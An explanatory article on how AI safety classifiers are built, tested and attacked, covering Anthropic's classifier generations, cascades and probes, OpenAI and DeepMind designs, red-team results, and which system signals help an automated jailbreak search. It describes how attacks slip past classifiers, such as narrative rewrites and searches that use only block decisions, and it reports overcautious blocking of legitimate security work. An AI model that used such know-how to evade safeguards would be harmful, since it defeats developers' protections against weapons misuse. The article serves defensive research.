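# Automated discovery of jailbreaks against safety classifiers: methods, evidence and defences

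## Language models, safety classifiers and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the text before it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A model that can explain a chemistry exercise may also be able to help someone make a chemical weapon, so developers put safeguards between the model and its users. One safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that assesses whether a request or an answer is dangerous and, if so, blocks it. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give dangerous help despite the safeguards. People first looked for jailbreaks by hand. Automated discovery uses a program to generate inputs, try them and keep the ones that work. Developers run such programs to find weaknesses in their own classifiers before attackers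 do.

### Refusal training and the second layer

The oldest safeguard is the model's own training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. This works on plain requests but fails on many that are crafted to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on an early classifier system, reports a test on a Claude model from October 2024 that had no protection beyond its own training. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known, and the model blocked 14% of them. The model is now two years old, and the figure does not estimate everyday failure, because ordinary traffic does not consist of the best known attacks. But attackers choose their inputs, so a hard test set is the relevant one for judging protection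 against them.

According to Kumari in *Explained*, developers train one model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and jailbreaks exploit the gap between these two aims. More refusal training also makes the model turn down more harmless requests. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of attacks and defences (short for "systematization of knowledge"), describes safety fine-tuning as a balance between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and adds that making models larger does not consistently make them more robust.

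Developers added a second layer of defence outside the model. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. If either classifier flags a problem, the system refuses or passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic does the latter with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Flagged requests initially went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the system notified the user of the switch. A classifier performs only one task, and its developer can retrain it against a new kind of attack without changing the assistant. An attacker has to get a single input past both the classifier and the model's own training.

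How much this helps depends heavily on the classifier. In Anthropic's test, the success rate of the 10,000 prompts fell from 86% to 4.4% once classifiers guarded the model, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that refusal training had let through. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reported a much smaller benefit from a similar experiment, which put two off-the-shelf filters, OpenAI's Moderation API and Llama-Guard-3, around a language model. Both filters improved on refusal training alone, but one automated attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the OpenAI filter sharply raised refusals on a set of harmless test requests. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the classifiers alone, but they do show that adding a classifier does not by itself guarantee strong protection.

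Developers don't rely on either layer alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes them as adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines imperfect safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that a single failure is not enough to cause harm. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by a governance research group, lists five practices in use: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the finished model, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing before release. Classifiers are the part of monitoring that acts within seconds, during the conversation, so attackers encounter them first.

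### What counts as a jailbreak

Microsoft's threat intelligence team, cited by Kumari, defines a jailbreak as a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. People use the word for failures that differ widely in severity. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and published screenshots and the model's alleged system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

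By the end of the same month, Anthropic was using "jailbreak" more loosely. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would normally have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported up to then as minor. Developers have an interest in a strict definition and hackers in a loose one, so any count of jailbreaks should state their grades.

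Research focuses mostly on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines these as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. Testers differ on how many requests, and how much detail, they demand. The paper's concern is the non-expert who wants to carry out a complex technical process. Such a person needs detailed help at many steps and cannot check whether an answer is right, so the help has to be dependable and a single lapse by the model would not be enough.

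Suppose, for illustration, that a project requires answers to 20 dangerous questions, and that a narrow jailbreak works on each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed on the first try is 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. Even with a probability of 0.9 per question, it is only about 12%. An attacker can improve these odds by retrying the failures, but each retry takes time and leaves another suspicious request in the developer's logs. With a universal jailbreak, the same technique gets answers to nearly all the questions, so the successes are no longer independent and their probabilities can't be multiplied in this way.

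The argument is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, where a single computer-generated finding, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, can do great damage on its own. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, assessors may therefore raise the severity of a narrow or unreliable technique if one of its outputs is harmful enough. Even so, most real cyberattacks have several stages, and a technique that covers them all is far more useful to an attacker than one that covers a single stage.

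Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually, and describes the aim as making narrow jailbreaks the only ones that can be found with few resources. On that view, robustness depends on how many resources an attacker needs, and the way to find out is to have people attack the system.

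Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and Anthropic also pays outsiders for what they find. The real-world relevance of a red team's results depends partly on what the team could see. A team with black-box access sees only what an ordinary user sees after sending a request, which is an answer, a refusal or a notice that a weaker model has taken over. It can't see the classifier's scores or the inner workings of the classifier or the language model. A developer's own staff can see all of this, and outside testers sometimes get access to part of it.

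### Why biology and cybersecurity

Safety training covers many topics, from self-harm to fraud. Dedicated classifiers are expensive to build and annoy users, so developers reserve them for areas where the model could give an attacker help that no search engine would, which is usually called uplift. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a competing model on its answers.

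Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted and is offered to selected partners. In their system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology and chemistry. It did not think the model had crossed its threshold for the creation of novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

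The evidence is firmer for cyber risks than for biological ones, because a tester can run a model in a simulated network and see how far it gets. The equivalent test in biology would require slow and costly laboratory work, and nobody should run the decisive experiment. In *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 report by The Irish Times, Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says, "You can't test biology end to end." In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman notes that scientists have not agreed on how large the AI risk in biology is. The case for strict biology classifiers therefore rests on partial tests of capability and on how bad the worst outcome would be.

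In both fields the classifier has to separate acceptable requests from harmful ones when the material is dual use, meaning that it serves defenders and researchers as well as attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Blocking every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would block this research too, but if the classifier allows anything that looks like research, attackers can get past it by presenting their requests as research.

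In cybersecurity the overlap between legitimate and harmful work is, if anything, larger, because testing a defence means attacking it. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from most to least harmful: prohibited use, such as building ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or running the break-in tests that companies commission against their own networks; low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find; and benign use, such as debugging or analysing logs. Anthropic says that in the high-risk category, the difference between legitimate and harmful work is who is doing it and under what authorization. The text of a request seldom settles either point, since anyone can claim to have permission, and better reading of the text can't fully solve that. For now, Anthropic blocks the whole high-risk category until it can verify users.

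The line between dangerous and harmless requests to find software flaws also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find, and to allow the discovery of those that many models can find. A request once considered dangerous can therefore become harmless because a competitor has released a better model.

Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research arm, Talos, that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to live incidents. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so blocking it is an error by Anthropic's own standard.

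### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier computes a score for how likely an exchange (a request and its answer) is to be harmful, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system intervenes. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the output classifier updates its score with every token and stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold.

Two rates describe the result:

- The detection rate is the number of dangerous exchanges that the classifier blocks, divided by the number of all dangerous exchanges.
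- The false positive rate is the number of harmless exchanges that it blocks, divided by the number of all harmless exchanges.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates or, at best, leaves one unchanged. To catch more dangerous exchanges without blocking more harmless ones, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two kinds better. Until then, the developer can only choose between missing more dangerous exchanges and blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

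Even a very low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous requests are so rare. Anthropic reported that a later version of its classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. To illustrate with otherwise invented numbers, if a service has 10 million exchanges a day and blocks 0.05% of them, it blocks 5,000. If 100 of the day's exchanges are dangerous and the classifier catches 95, the other 4,905 blocked exchanges are harmless.

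| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The system blocks 5,000 exchanges a day, and 95 of those blocks, or about 2%, are correct. The other 98% affect people who did nothing wrong. The share of correct blocks is low because the base rate is low, with only one dangerous exchange in every 100,000, and not because the classifier is bad. It catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and blocks only one in 2,000 harmless ones. If there were 1,000 dangerous exchanges a day instead of 100, with the same detection rate and the same 5,000 blocks, 19% of the blocks would be correct.

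A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. A developer who closed accounts after one block would mostly be closing those of students, nurses and programmers, which is a good reason to make the immediate consequence mild, such as an answer from a weaker model. In the same example, suppose that a lower threshold doubled the number of blocks to 10,000 and caught 99 dangerous exchanges instead of 95. Each of the four additional catches would come with about 1,250 additional false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the four exchanges could have led to, and many people would accept it to prevent a biological weapon.

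The 95% detection rate is the weakest number in the table. Treating it as a fixed property of the classifier is reasonable for people who type a dangerous request and give up when the system blocks it. But a program that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever passes is searching for the 5% that the classifier misses, and a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how long that search would take.

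## How safety classifiers are built and run

To train a classifier, a developer needs many examples of dangerous and harmless exchanges, but real examples of people getting help with chemical weapons are scarce. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues addressed this by having language models write the examples, guided by a set of rules in plain English. Anthropic has since redesigned most of the system, but it still generates training data for its 2026 classifiers this way.

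### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic calls the set of rules a constitution. It lists harmful kinds of content, such as purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and harmless kinds, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The harmless list was essential for keeping refusals down, presumably because a classifier trained without it can do well in training by treating any mention of chemicals as dangerous.

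The rules become training data in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training in refusing, writes requests that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Language models and other software produce variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label still holds.
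4. A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known kinds of jailbreak and composes new attacks for the training set.
5. The developers add harmless material collected from contractors, so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

Each synthetic example inherits its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label it by hand. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule, generate examples and retrain the classifier. But a vague rule, or one that the generating model applies incorrectly, produces many wrong labels. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally improved with more training data, more kinds of variants and a larger underlying model. The larger classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

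### Checking an answer while the model writes it

The first generation's input and output classifiers were both language models fine-tuned for this one task. Output classification was harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Checking only the finished answer would mean either delaying the whole response or letting the user see the text before it was checked. The output classifier therefore produced a score at each token, estimating from the text so far whether the whole answer would be harmful.

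Training adjusts the classifier to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = λ · L(next token) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is the correct label for the whole answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and pₜ is the probability of harm that the classifier assigns after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log(pₜ) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It discourages the model from moving too far from its original training, and the constant λ sets this term's weight.

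The remaining choice is how to compute pₜ. The simplest option is to use only the score at token t. This makes training stable but does not match how the system works in use, where stopping an answer is final. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the scores at three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the system stops at the second token, so the low third score has no effect. The alternative is to use the highest score so far, which gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. However, only the highest-scoring token then affects training, which can make training unstable. Over the first three-quarters of training, the team gradually moved from the single-token score to the highest score so far.

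### What the 2025 tests measured

The best-known results for the first generation come from two different systems. People spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that was too strict for real use. The compute overhead and refusal figures come from a later version, which those people did not attack.

To test the prototype, Anthropic recruited red teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the graders required full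 detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses this much should be hard to jailbreak, so the result mainly showed that strong protection was possible with a high refusal rate. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak was the result of a software error, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Because the classifier had worked and the fault was in the surrounding code, Anthropic now recommends testing the complete system.

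A smaller experiment used a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably this low because many participants had altered the questions so much to get them through that even an unprotected model's answers no longer counted as harmful.

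The later version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. It had a longer list of harmless content and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, used 23.7% more compute than the model alone, and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase is about 19 conversations and is not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the wider range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, well above the 0.38-point increase for the chemical-only version.

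In February 2025 Anthropic also invited the public to attack a version of Claude that had classifiers for chemical-weapons questions. Over one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In its later summary, Anthropic says that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty, apparently this event. This may be why some accounts of the first generation mention one universal jailbreak and others none.

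### Exchange classifiers

The first generation's output classifier judged answers without their context, so it could miss answers that look harmless by themselves but are harmful as replies to particular requests. The first change in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) was to replace the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the request before the model answers, then checks the request together with the growing answer, a batch of tokens at a time. This required no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when it received the whole exchange.

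Attacks on the older design also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers found little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two attacks suggested to them that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

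To compare designs, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against a rebuilt first-generation system, and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

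The rate fell by more than half, but the new rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would be expected to produce about four, and if queries were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer. An at least equally strong reason to use exchange classifiers is that they receive the request as well as the answer, which gives them strictly more information. They require 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model processes every answer instead of a smaller one.

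### Cascades

Most traffic is so plainly harmless that an expensive check is a waste. A cascade therefore runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, give the average cost as

cost = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. (Dangerous traffic is too rare to affect the bill.) To take invented numbers, suppose the first stage costs 1 unit and the second costs 50. If the first stage escalates 2% of exchanges, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units, against 50 for running the expensive classifier on everything. If it escalates 10%, the cost rises to 6 units.

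Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage, because a flag only triggers a second check that the user never notices. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second, and the team set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A newer and better-optimised second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of 3 by itself, so the cascade contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

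An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage flags 99% of dangerous exchanges and the second flags 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 94%. This loss does not always show up on a fixed set of test prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than the second stage alone, because the two models made different mistakes and the first stage removed some of the second's false positives. They warned that this advantage might not last against people who adapt their attacks, if the weaker first stage is easier to fool.

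Bounty hunters found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against Anthropic's cascade, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of the five worked on all eight questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has also used automated search against Anthropic's classifiers. Bounty results show what participants can do in the time they choose to give, which can be well short of what specialists with automated tools can do.

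### Linear probes

A cascade gets much cheaper if its first stage can reuse work that the language model has already done. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

pₜ = σ(W · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ contains the activations at token t, W contains the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is the logit, and a logit of 0 gives a probability of one half.

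Running a probe takes very little computation compared with running a language model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful answer may open with several sentences that could just as easily appear in a harmless one, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag those. The team made two changes to address this.

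The first is smoothing. Training uses the average logit over the last 16 tokens, written sₜ, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag. The second is a loss that gives the tokens unequal weights:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(sₜ)), with wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/τ)

The weights wₜ sum to 1 and are largest where the probe's harm score is highest. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are.

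For example, an exchange with scores of −3, −3 and +3 gets weights of about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, because the two low scores hardly count. With equal weights it would be about 2.05, and training would push the probe to raise its scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the loss is about 3.03, compared with 1.05 under equal weights. The weighting therefore penalises the probe only slightly for waiting until the harm appears but heavily for one confident false alarm, which suits a system in which a single flag ends the answer.

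The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not used in training. When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

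It is less clear whether probes hold up under direct attack. Anthropic argues that they are harder to fool because a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that probes could be less robust, partly because they belong to the model that the attacker is manipulating. The 7,000 exchanges can't settle this question because the people who wrote them were attacking other systems.

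### The combined system

Anthropic's final design uses a probe as the first stage and has it vote again in the second. The probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, for example, the weighted average is +0.65. Averaging helps most when the two make different mistakes. On the red-team data, the probe and the external classifier agreed less in their rankings than two external classifiers did. The weights were tuned on the same data used to measure success, which tends to make results look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

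Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems. The table gives compute relative to the first generation's classifiers.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
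| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This reduction is the clearest gain of the second generation. Compute is no longer much of a reason to leave a model without a classifier.

Refusals fell by less than the usual comparison suggests. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% by comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. But the rebuilt first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third relative to that system, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated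 about 5.5% of traffic that month, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges passed the second check.

Human red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first generation's rate, so they are probably a real improvement. The ranking among the three depends on only a handful of vulnerabilities. The comparison also isn't exact, because for the last two campaigns Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. All of these tests concerned CBRN weapons, and the results don't carry over to cybersecurity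 classifiers such as those on Claude Fable 5.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI uses a similar layered system. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" that OpenAI added to its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. The monitor detected requests about biological and chemical threats and instructed the model to withhold dangerous advice. With GPT-5, OpenAI put a fast topic classifier before the check that takes more compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checked whether a conversation was about biology, while the first stage of their own cascade at Anthropic checks for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter has a simpler task and so may be harder to fool, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

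OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of the two larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, and can intervene while the model is writing. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the classifiers pause a suspicious answer and send it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It accepts that this will inconvenience some harmless users, who can retry their request on a less capable model. OpenAI has since released newer models, whose system cards are on its *Deployment safety* page.

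The designs are easier to compare than their performance. OpenAI says it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards, and Anthropic leaves out some details for the same reason.

Google DeepMind has published more on the probes themselves. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input and only one layer of the model, whereas Anthropic's read all layers and both the input and the answer. The main obstacle was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they make up one nine-thousandth of the average.

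One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but a long prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score, and one probe that did this flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The team's chosen design averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens, and then uses the highest window average. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The table compares the chosen probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier.

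| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks in disguised prompts | False positives on harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe has nearly as low an overall error as the language model and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Overall error counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which suits a service with very few attackers among its users. Even so, the selected probe flagged about one in fifteen of the harmless security questions that professional defenders ask, and the language model flagged one in seven.

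DeepMind's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in having two thresholds. The probe decides the prompts it scores as clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. In a separate result, a cascade made fewer errors than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Both results have wide error bars. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

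The middle column of the table shows a worrying result. The team had another model rewrite each attack as part of a longer narrative and kept the versions that still drew a harmful answer. The selected probe missed more than four in ten of these attacks, even though it had almost solved the problem of length. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

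## What automated search needs from the system it tests

In an automated search for jailbreaks, one program proposes inputs, the guarded system responds, and a judge rates how much of the blocked help each response contains. The ratings guide the next proposals, and the cycle repeats until an input works well enough or the budget runs out. Language models can both propose inputs and judge responses, so a search needs little human attention once it is running.

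The developer controls only the guarded system and can't stop an attacker from running the other two parts. But the developer decides what the system reveals after each attempt, which affects how quickly the search can improve.

Judging the output is sometimes the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker can run code to see whether it works but has no such quick test in biology. A judge that scores confident nonsense as real instructions will steer the search towards more nonsense.

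### What the search can see

The most demanding methods need access to the system's internals, especially the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A program can use the weights to calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, so it relies much less on trial and error. Developers withhold the weights by running the model only on their own servers. This doesn't affect chat users, but it prevents researchers from examining the model directly and companies from running it on their own machines to keep their data private.

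If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. Keeping the weights private protects only partly, because an input that works on a public model sometimes works on a private one. Classifiers that read activations may be less vulnerable to such transfer. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so a public model may reveal little about a private model's classifier.

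Outside testers lose the most when a developer keeps a model's internals private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need full ("white-box") access to a system so that they can study how the model works inside and retrain it to see what it can do. It argues that they also need background information about the system, and describes ways to give them white-box access without leaking the model.

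Other methods need only numerical scores. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.6. A user cannot distinguish a request that scored 0.95 from one that scored 0.65, because the system blocks both, but a program that receives the scores can identify which came closer to passing. Withholding the scores does little harm to honest users. A microbiologist whose request scored 0.61 might like to know that it was borderline, but an explanation in words would be more useful.

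The language model also produces scores, which are the probabilities it gave to each token. Withholding these has a bigger downside, because developers who build products on the model can use them to find answers the model was unsure of and send those to a person. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, treats access to these log probabilities as a separate level of access.

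Testers also lose information when they can't see scores. A dangerous request that the classifier lets through with a score of 0.59 points to a threshold that is slightly too high, while one that gets through with a score of 0.05 points to a gap in what the classifier has learned. These problems need different fixes, but a tester who sees only whether a request got through can't tell them apart.

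Many search methods need only the system's written replies, which the developer can't withhold because they are the product. The developer can withhold the reasoning behind a refusal, the exact wording of its policy and any text that the output classifier has not yet checked. Withholding any of these inconveniences honest users. A vague refusal leaves a student guessing which part of a question caused the problem, and holding back text until it is checked delays the answer. But a refusal that names the offending part helps a search program as much as it helps the student.

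*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box access as the minimum for auditors. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the results show how the system behaves. They can also reuse the same audit after the developer changes the model's design, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form. These properties help attackers too. They can run a search program that only sends and receives text against a new model the day it comes out.

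The least informative signal is whether the system blocked the request. If every attempt is blocked, this signal doesn't show which came closest to succeeding. A search that relies on it usually needs many more queries than one with access to scores, and each blocked query leaves a record that could help the developer detect the search. Even so, a search can succeed using only block decisions, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) showed in tests on biology classifiers.

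A developer could also try to hide block decisions, for instance by passing flagged requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5 about the switch. If it did not, a security analyst might rely on a poor answer, believing it came from the stronger model. Outside testers would struggle to measure the detection and false positive rates, since they could not tell a block from an ordinary bad answer. Hiding the decision would therefore do a lot of harm to honest users and testers, and the gain in security is uncertain because an attacker might still notice the drop in quality.

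For most other information, a developer can avoid the conflict by showing testers more than it shows the public. Before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special connection that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' labels in real time and the safety monitor's written reasoning. UK AISI received the labels and reasoning too, along with the exact wording of the policy. OpenAI says the extra information let the private testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have.

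Giving testers this access exposes more weaknesses before release but makes the results harder to interpret. If they need ten hours to find a jailbreak, an attacker with ordinary access and similar skill would probably need longer. Ten hours is therefore a cautious estimate of the protection and does not predict when an attacker will succeed.

### Getting past the model and getting past the classifier

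Studies of automated jailbreaking often test only the model's own refusals. Getting the same input past a classifier as well is harder, so the success rates from these studies don't apply to the whole system, though people often quote them as if they did.

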